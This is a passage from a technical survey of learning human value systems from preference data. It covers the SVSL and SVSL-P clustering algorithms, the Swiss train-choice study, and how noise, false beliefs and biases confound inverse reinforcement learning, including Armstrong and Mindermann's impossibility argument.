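It might seem simpler to fit the reward vector first, freeze it and then look for weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show with a small counterexample why this can fail. An agent ranks three options a, c, b on the first value and b, c, a on the second, and overall prefers a to b and b to c. Two reward vectors both match every judgement about the separate values:

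| Option | First reward vector | Second reward vector |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| c | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Under the first vector, weights of (0.6, 0.4) give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the agent's order. Under the second vector, no weights can produce that order, because preferring a to b requires the first value to weigh more than the second, and preferring b to c requires the opposite. A learner that kept the second vector fixed would wrongly conclude that the agent has no linear value system.

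The problem is again that plain labels don't show how far apart the options are. The joint method uses people's overall preferences to help estimate those distances. This improves the fit but makes the weights harder to interpret, since a weight of 0.6 now refers to a scale that the agent's own choices helped to set.

### How the algorithm searches

The algorithm, which the later paper calls SVSL, represents the reward vector with neural networks and keeps a list of weights for each group, up to a maximum number that the user sets. It is a version of expectation-maximisation with all-or-nothing membership. In the assignment step, each agent joins the group whose weighting best matches its overall preferences. In the refitting step, gradient descent adjusts the weights and the reward vector to reduce

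$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{repr}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\,\mathcal{L}_{v_i}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy for the agents' overall preferences, and each $\mathcal{L}_{v_i}$ is the same loss for their judgements about one value. The middle term rewards differences between the groups. It compares their predicted probabilities because a count of disagreements has no useful gradient for training.

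Without the multipliers $\lambda_i$, the networks could predict overall preferences better by distorting what the values mean. For example, they could score a cheap route as comfortable because people like cheap routes. The algorithm therefore records the best coherence reached for each value. When coherence drops below that level, the algorithm raises the multiplier, which increases the penalty for errors about that value. When coherence stays at its best level, the multiplier slowly decays.

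To escape poor groupings, an outer loop keeps a memory of candidate solutions, between four and eight in the 2025 experiments. It repeatedly picks one, favouring the better ones, and sometimes mutates it. A mutation either deletes a group and spreads its members among the other groups, or starts a new group by moving each agent into it with a probability of 10%. It also adds random noise to the networks and the weights. The algorithm then refines the result with more assignment and refitting steps and returns it to the memory. When the memory is full, the algorithm removes the worst candidate, but it always keeps those with the best coherence and the best ratio.

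### Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL on real people's choices from Vrtic and Axhausen's Swiss study of tilting trains. In that study, 388 passengers each answered nine questions about which of two train routes they would take, giving 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway, which is the interval between trains.

The researchers assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They decided which route promoted each value by rule, without asking the passengers. They counted the quicker route as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a route with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. In the other 28% of cases, they left the comfort ranking to the network. Coherence reached 1.0 in every run, but this only means that the networks learned the researchers'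 rules, and is no evidence that passengers agree about comfort.

With a single group, the model matched 80.7% of choices and put 99% of the weight on comfort. The paper suggests that the open cases may be responsible. The comfort network also takes time and cost as inputs, so in those cases it could give a high comfort score to whichever route people tended to choose. The weight on comfort therefore probably reflects a good deal besides comfort.

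With three groups, averaged over ten runs, the results were as follows.

| Group | Passengers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| All | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

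Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar groups ordered 43% of the pairs differently. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, yet business travellers were concentrated in the time group and shoppers in the cost group. The cost group also had lower incomes and fewer cars.

The business result is fairly convincing, with about 20 business travellers in the time group compared with about eight if they were evenly spread. The shopping result could easily be chance, since it amounts to about six people instead of three. The pattern appeared consistently across runs, but every run used the same passengers.

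Trip purpose also complicates the interpretation. A business traveller whose employer pays for the ticket has a reason to choose the faster train even if they don't value time more than other people do. Each passenger's record covers only one kind of trip, so it's impossible to separate what a person values from what the trip required using this data. The paper lists separating the two as future work.

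The data did not determine the number of groups either. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, up to twelve. The ratio was best with two groups, but with two the model matched only 81.5% of choices, so the authors preferred three. Going from one group to three explains about one more choice for every three passengers. Some of that gain would appear even if everyone had the same values, because each passenger is assigned whichever of the three weightings best fits their nine choices.

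Several variants show how much the method gives up to keep the meanings of the values intact. Each of them used a single group.

| Variant | Choices matched | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.7% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Reward vector fitted first, then frozen | 75.0% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Multipliers held at a low constant | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| One reward with no values | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower |

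The third row shows the distortion that the multipliers are meant to prevent. The fit improves by nine points, but "time efficiency" stops meaning a shorter journey in about a third of cases. The authors conclude from the last row that people's choices are more complex than a weighted sum of easily understood values. Overfitting could also explain the 96.4%. Each passenger compared different pairs of routes, and the study describes no held-out choices, so a flexible network could have partly memorised the answers.

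### Asking about the trajectories that policies produce

A fixed set of comparisons is also limiting for sequences of choices, because a reward vector may rank the compared trajectories well and still be wrong about others. A policy trained on that reward vector will be steered towards trajectories whose scores are wrongly high. SVSL-P, the 2026 version, therefore trains policies during learning and queries agents about the trajectories these policies produce.

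The algorithm starts by running SVSL on a fixed dataset until representativeness and coherence on every value reach 0.85. It then trains a single policy network that takes a list of weights as input, so one network can act for every group. In the Firefighters test, the algorithm pauses every 500 steps, picks 11 of the 15 agents at random and asks each to compare 300 pairs of recent trajectories, on each value and overall. It reassigns the agents to groups, refits the weights and the reward vector, rescores its stored experience with the new rewards and resumes training the policy. It also merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

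SVSL-P builds on PbMORL, a method by Mu, Luan and Jia that also learns a reward vector and a policy from comparisons. PbMORL can use questions about which trajectory is better under any weighting, including ones that nobody holds. SVSL-P uses only questions about agents' own preferences and their own understanding of each value, which are much more natural for a person to answer.

The method still requires far more answers than people could give. Over 200,000 training steps, the Firefighters settings imply about 88,000 pairs per agent, or 264,000 answers. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 700 hours. Simulated agents answer instantly, but the authors acknowledge that real applications would have to use fewer queries.

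### Two simulated societies

The 2026 tests use a smaller version of Firefighters that omits the floors and has 400 states and 5 actions. Its society has 15 agents, three for each of five weightings of professionalism and proximity. In the second environment, Multivalued Car, a car crosses a grid of roads. Its values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy areas). Its society has 28 agents, two for each of 14 weightings.

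Each agent compared trajectories of mixed quality, 80% of them from a nearly optimal policy for its weights and the rest from random behaviour. The researchers set aside half of each agent's comparisons for testing. PbMORL does not form groups, so they assigned each agent to the best of a range of evenly spaced weightings and dropped the weightings that nobody used. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report these averages over ten runs:

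| Society | Method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence, by value | Conciseness | 2026 ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.067 | 0.074 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.051 | 0.139 |
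| Multivalued Car | PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 0.031 | 0.130 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.088 |

The values are listed in the order professionalism, proximity for Firefighters and achievement, safety, comfort for Multivalued Car. SVSL-P had the highest representativeness and coherence in both societies. It improved on PbMORL most clearly in the meanings of the values, especially safety, where coherence rose from 0.750 to 0.883. Even SVSL-P's reward for comfort disagreed with the agents on a quarter of the pairs, so a weight on "comfort" in Multivalued Car partly reflects something other than what the agents mean by comfort.

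The groups are much less distinct than those in the train study. A conciseness of 0.049 means that the two most similar Firefighters groups disagree on about one pair in twenty. The paper suggests that many different weightings in these environments may produce nearly the same rankings, which would also explain how four to six groups can represent 14 weightings so well. The number of groups therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many value systems a society contains.

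Which method does better overall in Firefighters also depends on the ratio used. Applied to the average scores, the 2025 ratio would give SVSL about 1.9 and SVSL-P about 1.5, so SVSL, the older method, would do better with its two well-separated groups. In Multivalued Car, SVSL-P does better under both ratios.

SVSL-P sometimes found two groups with different preferences but policies that behaved identically. The paper describes this as a limitation, since a designer who wants one policy per group gains nothing from the second group. It could be an advantage for describing a population, because trajectories alone would never reveal the difference. But the split could also be unnecessary, and the reported scores are not enough to tell which is the case.

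### When people disagree about what a value means

In both simulated societies, every agent judged the values by the same true reward vector. The experiments therefore test whether the method can find a shared meaning when one exists, but not what it does when agents' meanings differ.

Fairness is a good test case because it has so many definitions. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) offers a common notation for several of them, including equality, equity, group fairness and individual fairness. They can rank the same options differently. In one example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), three people who value six goods differently have to divide them. Two of the possible divisions give them these payoffs:

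| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| Envy-free | 52 | 48 | 51 | 151 |

In the equal division, each person would rather have somebody else's share. In the envy-free one, nobody would.

Suppose someone cares only about fairness, understands it as freedom from envy, and picks the second division. An observer measures fairness by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, and considers total benefit the only other value. To the observer, this person has given up 4 points of fairness for 16 points of total benefit, which implies a fairness weight of at most 0.8, although the true weight is 1. If the envy-free division instead had the lower total, the equal division would score higher on both of the observer's values. No weighting could then explain the choice, and the observer would treat it as an error.

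SVSL has some protection against this mistake, because it also learns from people's judgments of which option is fairer. Those judgments would contradict the shared reward and lower its coherence. But coherence is an average, so it can hide a large minority. If 30% of people hold a different idea of fairness and the two ideas conflict on 20% of the pairs, a reward that matches the majority's idea has a coherence of 0.94. That would not look alarming, since SVSL-P scored 0.951 on proximity in Firefighters, where all the agents agreed about its meaning. The minority would then probably end up in a group with a low weight on fairness, or in one that represents them badly.

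The authors defend the assumption of shared meanings by pointing to a near-consensus in fields such as medicine and by noting that comparing people's weights requires a common definition. The second point is true, but it is a reason to want a shared meaning and doesn't show that one exists. They concede that the assumption may fail, for instance in multicultural societies.

The medical evidence cited in the 2026 paper is thin. It comes from *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (2025), for which Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues spent several months working out definitions with three doctors at a Barcelona hospital. They produced clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence and three norms for autonomy, but found no clear norms for justice, the principle closest to fairness. The rest of the work is a plan for a larger study, partly to find out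 whether meanings differ between departments, hospitals and countries.

The plan by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does show how one could test for shared meaning. Ten doctors and nurses would judge 150 realistic but invented cases, with three of them judging each case. For every case, they would say whether a medical action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of the four principles. Because several people would judge the same case, one value at a time, their answers would directly show where they disagree about what a value means. The Swiss train data could not support this check even if passengers had judged comfort themselves, because no two passengers compared the same routes.

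A test for SVSL would also need options on which rival meanings conflict, such as the two divisions above, and enough answers from each person to calculate that person's coherence. In the example with the 30% minority, the majority would score 1.0 and the minority 0.8, a difference that the average hides. Learning error alone would tend to affect everyone's score about equally. Researchers could then fit a separate reward to the minority's judgements and check whether it predicts their remaining answers better than the shared one does. SVSL already collects the necessary judgements, and its authors list groundings that differ between agents as future work.

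If the test did find two meanings, the observer could treat them as two values. *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) describes values as taxonomies, in which a general concept like fairness branches into more specific ones and ends in properties that a computer can check. In a mutual-aid community, for example, fairness might mean not asking for more help than one has volunteered. If "equal shares" and "freedom from envy" were separate entries in the reward vector, people who meant different things by fairness would weight those entries differently, and nobody would look indifferent to fairness because of the difference in meaning. But each extra entry adds a weight to estimate and another question about every pair.

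## Noisy choices, mistakes and systematic biases

A driver with settled priorities can still take the wrong road. Some errors are random slips. Others come from missing knowledge, since a newcomer may not yet know how long each route takes, or from a false belief, such as overestimating how often the highway jams. Still others come from a systematic bias, which pushes a driver's choices in the same direction every time. Random slips average out over many trips, but false beliefs and biases don't, and an observer who ignores them will mistake their effects for the driver's values.

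### Noise or diversity

Suppose the highway gets 60% of all trips between the two routes in the running example. Compared with the city route, it loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability. For a driver with efficiency weight $w$, its advantage is therefore

$$0.8(1-w) - 0.3w = 0.8 - 1.1w$$

Under the exponential rule, a 60% share means that $\beta$ times this advantage equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. With $\beta = 1$ that gives an efficiency weight of 0.36, which would mean that drivers are careless and care mostly about fuel. With $\beta = 5$ it gives 0.65, which would mean that they choose more carefully and care mostly about time. The same share also fits a city where every driver always takes the better route but drivers value time and fuel differently, with 60% of them having a weight below 0.73, where the routes tie, and 40% above it.

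Two further observations tell these cities apart.

| Explanation | Highway share | Drivers who use one route on all of three trips | Share taking a route that is 0.3 better on both values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.36, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Weight 0.65, $\beta = 5$ | 60% | 28% | 82% |
| Perfect choosers with different weights | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Observing repeated trips by the same driver identifies the perfect choosers, because they never switch routes. It doesn't help distinguish the two noisy cities, where every driver takes the highway with probability 0.6, so the observer needs to see choices between different options. If one route beats another by 0.3 on both values, its total advantage is 0.3 for everyone, since the weights sum to one. How often people take it therefore depends only on $\beta$. As an earlier section noted, an observer can't learn a perfect chooser's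 weights from such a choice, but it is very useful for measuring noise. About 50 observations would usually be enough to distinguish a city where drivers take the better route 57% of the time from one where they take it 82% of the time.

Most populations will contain both noise and diversity, and repeated trips can measure the mixture. Let $p_i$ be driver $i$'s probability of taking the highway, with an average of 0.6 and a variance of $v$ across drivers. The expected share of drivers who use the same route on two trips is

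$$E\big[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\big] = 0.52 + 2v$$

If 52% of drivers repeat their choice, $v$ is zero and the drivers are all alike. If all of them repeat it, $v$ is at its maximum of 0.24. If 76% repeat it, stable differences between drivers account for half of the variation in choices.

This calculation treats each trip as a new decision. A driver who picked a route by coin toss on the first day and has taken it since would therefore appear to choose without error and to have firm values. Even stable differences between drivers may be in what they know or how carefully they choose, rather than in what they care about.

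### How much error the value-system experiments contain

The experiments by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hardly test any of this. In the single-agent study, the learner assumed exactly the same rule that the simulated firefighters used to choose. The same holds for Roadworld, where the learner matched the visitation counts of perfectly consistent drivers with zero error. A noisy policy could not have done this, because it gives every route some probability.

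In the society study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe no errors in the agents' answers, which follow from each agent's true weights and the true reward vector. The randomness is in the trajectories that the agents compared. A fifth of these came from random behaviour, and the nearly optimal policies behind the rest took a random action one time in ten. During training the algorithm softens the labels from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.9, but only to keep the networks from becoming overconfident, not to simulate mistakes.

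Real answers would contain errors, and where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. Suppose an agent has compared 100 pairs, and two candidate groups have weightings that disagree on five of them, about the same rate of disagreement as between the two most similar groups the method found in Firefighters. Only those five pairs affect which of the two groups the agent is assigned to. If the agent answers each pair wrongly with probability 10%, a majority of the five will point to the wrong group less than 1% of the time. But people tend to err when two options are nearly equal in value, and similar weightings disagree mostly on such pairs. With an error rate of 40% on those five pairs, the agent is assigned to the wrong group about 32% of the time.

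Errors would also affect when the algorithm starts training policies, which it does only once representativeness and coherence reach 0.85. If one answer in five were wrong, even the true value system would match only about 80% of the answers, so the algorithm could reach the threshold only by fitting some of the wrong ones.

### Beliefs against preferences

Economists have worked on the same inference problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they arrived at closely related mathematics, including the exponential rule.

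They interpret the randomness differently, though. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the best action, but its choices look random to the observer because it knows things the observer does not. If the unseen part of each option's value follows an extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the exponential rule results. For example, a driver who usually takes the highway may sometimes go through the city to drop a child at school. The fitted weights are the same under either interpretation, but a navigation system that treats the city trips as mistakes would try to correct a driver who had a good reason for them.

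It also complicates the test in which one route is better on both values. If someone takes the worse route for a reason that is missing from the list of values, the observer will underestimate how carefully that person chooses.

False beliefs are harder to deal with than missing reasons, because they push in one direction. An agent that plans ahead values an action by

$$Q(s,a) = R_j(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

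where $\hat P$ stands for the dynamics that the agent believes in, which may differ from the real ones. Choices depend on differences in $Q$, and both the reward and the beliefs enter into $Q$. A change in one can therefore imitate a change in the other.

Suppose the highway takes 1.9 hours when it is clear and 2.9 hours when it jams, which happens on 20% of days. The average is 2.1 hours, as before. A driver who thinks it jams on half of days expects 2.4 hours, which changes the highway's advantage in the driver's eyes from $0.8 - 1.1w$ to $0.8 - 1.4w$. With a true weight of 2/3 and $\beta = 10$, the driver takes the highway on 21% of trips. An observer who assumes the driver's beliefs are accurate infers a weight of 0.85, and watching more trips on the same two routes makes the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

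Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. That is reasonable for a commuter with years of experience and much less so for a tourist. An observer who can collect different data has other options, such as looking at choices that the belief does not affect. Between two city streets scoring (−1.5, −1.9) and (−1.7, −1.6), a driver with a weight of 2/3 would take the quicker one on 58% of trips, and a driver with a weight of 0.85 would take it on 78%. The observer could also ask drivers how long the highway usually takes, or show them the current travel time before they set off and see whether their choice changes. A driver who switches to the highway after seeing the real figure was probably misinformed.

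Large datasets don't correct for systematic biases. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google Maps fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16% to 24%. Random noise hardly matters with that many trips, but if most drivers overestimate the jams on some road, the model will still learn that they dislike the road.

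### The impossibility argument

False beliefs are one example of a more general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about someone's reward function without assuming anything about how rational that person is. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the planner $p$ is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

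For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. One such planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows the whole policy.

Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Rescaling a reward, for example, does not change which behaviour is best, and an observer can resolve some of the others by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. More environments do not help when the planner is unknown, because it can behave differently in each one. The possible loss is also large, as Armstrong and Mindermann show by applying an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals. Under that theorem, every policy has some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

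Results of this kind usually go away once the observer prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they point to three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere) and just follows $\pi$.
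- The person earns a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes and picks the most rewarding action at every step.
- The person loses 1 for each of those actions and picks the least rewarding action at every step.

A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to output any of these absurd pairs. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum possible complexity, at least in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

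A sensible pair of planner $p$ and reward function $R$ produces the same behaviour as the pair $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two pairs are also about equally complex, so behaviour and simplicity together cannot distinguish a driver who wants short, clean trips and plans well from one who wants long, dirty trips and gets every decision backwards.

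The argument also requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and give reasons for but do not prove. A sensible pair has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person from one occasion to another. The policy does not seem to contain any of this information.

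This part of the argument can be challenged because human behaviour is itself very complex. The complexity of human values and biases therefore does not show that a program describing them would be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, describing the goals and the imperfections could be the shortest way to generate what they do. The reasoning may also be too broad. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can construct absurd pairs there too, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that will happen, yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

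I don't think the comparison rescues simplicity, however.

 

The argument from negation still holds, because flipping the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a program's length. It is also unclear whether people have anything like a reward function that the simplest program could recover. If they don't, the observer partly chooses where to draw the line between what someone wants and how they fall short of it, and that choice can't be settled by looking for the simplest program.

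Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

The value-system model already restricts what drivers can want in several ways. Non-negative weights exclude a driver who wants long, dirty trips, and weights that sum to one exclude a driver who wants nothing. Because the reward vector is learned from judgements about each value, the reward cannot consist of following the policy. These restrictions still don't determine the weights. A driver who always takes the city route could have an efficiency weight of only 0.3, but would then have to believe that the highway takes nearly 3.7 hours. If the observer assumes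 that drivers are never wrong by more than 0.3 hours, the weight must be at least 0.57. With accurate beliefs, it would have to be at least 0.73. A limit on how wrong people can be therefore limits their possible weights, but the observer has to get the limit on errors from a source other than the choices.

### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

Every model of human choice is wrong to some extent. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) show mathematically which errors the inference can tolerate under the standard models. The answer depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for.

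If the observer only wants to know which behaviour is best, the exponential model gives the right answer as long as the agent's most likely action in each state is one of the best ones, whatever form the noise takes. If the observer wants a reward that ranks all policies correctly, the agent has to follow the exponential rule, but the observer can be wrong about $\beta$. None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the dynamics or about how heavily the agent discounts the future.

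Even the forgiving case does not cover the driver who overestimates the jams, because this driver is most likely to choose the city route although the highway is better at a weight of 2/3.

The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ does not carry over to value weights either. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of states and actions, so a wrong $\beta$ only rescales it. Here the reward vector fixes the scale and the weights must sum to one, so a wrong $\beta$ changes the weights themselves. This is why the same 60% share gave a weight of 0.36 at one value of $\beta$ and 0.65 at another.

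### Modelling and learning biases

If a bias is well understood, the observer can build it into the model of choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is immediately available. The method works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases make the observed choices probable.

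In one example from Evans and colleagues, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The route is evidence of temptation, because a person who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a closer branch. An observer who assumes good planning would instead conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. Similarly, a driver who heads for the highway, sees the queue at the ramp and turns back into the city reveals more than one who goes through the city from the start. Evans and colleagues also found that people who saw such choices often explained them by temptation or ignorance, consistent with the model's inferences.

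This approach requires the observer to know which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, used a neural network to learn the planner from data instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this requires an extra assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, the observer knows the true reward for some tasks and can use them to learn how the agent plans. In the other, the network starts as a nearly optimal planner, and training changes it only as far as needed to fit the behaviour.

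The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the errors from using a neural network as an approximate planner outweighed the gain. Better networks might change this. Of the two assumptions, the one about known rewards seems more practical for inferring values. An observer could pay drivers to reach a destination as fast as possible, so that their goal is known, and measure how far they fall short. Their mistakes would probably not reflect their values, although people may plan more carefully when money is at stake.

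To measure how much inference depends on having the right model, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various planning flaws and compared an observer who knew the flaw with one who assumed ordinary noise. The observer who assumed noise did much worse, and sometimes would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess. An observer who knew the flaw could learn more from an irrational agent than from a perfectly rational one. The two routes are a simple example. The choices of a perfectly rational driver show only which side of 0.73 the weight is on, but an observer who knows a noisy driver's $\beta$ can infer the weight itself from the driver's switching between routes.

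### Agents that are still learning

Most of this work assumes that the agent's policy stays fixed, but a newcomer's policy changes as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone gradually discover what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards the learner experiences.

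What the observer can infer depends on how the learner improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero over time. When the learner repeats a single choice, the observer can find the best action by simply guessing that it is the learner's most recent one. The total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the limit on the learner's loss by at most 1. With several states, the observer remembers the last action in each, and the excess is at most the number of states.

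But the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method, there is a no-regret learner for which the average error in the estimated reward never shrinks. Once a learner has settled on option a, its choices don't reliably show how b compares with c, and its early experiments need not follow any pattern.

Their other model makes the stronger assumption that the learner always chooses by the exponential rule, applied to its current estimates, which approach the true rewards over time. If $\beta$ is known and the total reward is fixed, the observer can then recover the full reward by finding the one that reproduces the learner's overall choice frequencies. The early trips distort these frequencies, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a comparable guarantee holds for predicting the learner's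 eventual policy.

The distortion can persist after the driver's beliefs become accurate. Suppose the driver with a weight of 2/3 and $\beta = 10$ overestimates the jams for the first ten trips and then has accurate beliefs. An observer who fits all the trips together would expect to estimate a weight of 0.85 after 10 trips, 0.75 after 20 and 0.68 after 100. Dropping the early trips would help, but the observer would need to know when the learning stopped.

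Both models also assume that the learner's beliefs eventually become correct. But a perfectly consistent driver who wrongly believes that the highway is slow will never take it, and so will never discover the mistake. People need some noise in their choices, or some curiosity, to improve their beliefs, and those who settle early into a habit may keep false beliefs for years.

### Using limits on error instead of a model of choice

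*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator comes with a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible return, and does not model how they err. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

Suppose a driver takes the highway on 60% of trips and $\epsilon$ is 0.05 per trip. If the highway is better, the shortfall is $0.4(0.8 - 1.1w)$, because 40% of trips use the worse route. If the city is better, it is $0.6(1.1w - 0.8)$. The shortfall stays within 0.05 only if the efficiency weight $w$ is between 0.61 and 0.80. This rules out the weight of 0.36 that fitted the same share at $\beta = 1$, because a driver with that weight would lose 0.16 per trip. The observer gets an interval instead of a single number but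 need not assume that the driver's errors follow any particular rule.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that doing so must shrink the set if the newcomer has a small enough limit and spends enough time on combinations of state and action that the existing demonstrators don't cover. For example, if the existing demonstrators cover 100 combinations and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on others, a limit below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks. This is less strict than it sounds, because in their theory the rewards of all combinations sum to one, so individual rewards are tiny.

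Kim and colleagues also show that the demonstrators don't have to be good. The set of candidate rewards converges to the right ones if some mixture of demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and has small limits on how much it loses. It can also converge when all the demonstrators are mediocre, provided that they cover enough of the environment and their limits are tight. A driver who loses exactly as much as declared is informative, since any reward that made the driver look even slightly worse would break the limit. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer, while maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a constant error. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it is a common mistake.

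The limits have to come from outside the behaviour, so they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. For a population, the more serious problem is that the method looks for rewards that suit all demonstrators at once. If one driver always uses the city route and another always uses the highway, each with a limit of 0.05, the city driver's weight must be at least 0.68 and the highway driver's at most 0.77. Combining the two leaves weights between 0.68 and 0.77, as though both drivers were almost indifferent. If their real weights are 0.9 and 0.2, the result excludes both, and the observer gets no warning because some weights still pass every test. Intersecting the sets within one person's trips, or within a group whose members share their values, avoids this, but the observer then has to know the groups first.

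### How errors distort the picture of a population

The consequences for a population depend on whether people share their errors. If every driver overestimates the jams in the same way, an observer who assumes accurate beliefs will overestimate everyone's efficiency weight by a factor of 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27, up to the maximum of 1. A weight of 0.4 becomes 0.51 and a weight of 2/3 becomes 0.85. The drivers' order and groups mostly stay the same, so the observer could still tell who cares more about efficiency, but would judge the city as a whole to be more impatient than it is. Comparing drivers would not reveal the error, because none of them has accurate beliefs.

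Errors that differ between drivers cause a different problem. All the drivers in this table have an efficiency weight of 2/3, and the observer assumes that each has accurate beliefs and $\beta = 10$.

| Driver | Highway share | Inferred efficiency weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, $\beta = 10$ | 66% | 0.67 |
| Overestimates jams, $\beta = 10$ | 21% | 0.85 |
| Accurate beliefs, very careful ($\beta = 50$) | 97% | 0.42 |
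| Accurate beliefs, careless ($\beta = 1$) | 52% | 0.72 |

A clustering method would probably report an efficiency-minded group and a sustainability-minded group, although all four drivers want the same thing. The careful driver seems to value sustainability more only because their choices are more consistent. On these two routes, carelessness moves the estimate towards 0.73, where the routes tie, so a population of careless drivers would also seem to agree more than it does.

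Skill and information often vary with age, income, or length of residence, so these false groups may match facts that the algorithm never saw. Researchers might take the match as confirmation of real differences in values, as the Swiss train study did with trip purpose. For example, if newcomers overestimate the jams, an observer could wrongly conclude that they care more about speed than long-time residents do, and a city that planned its roads accordingly would be acting on that error.

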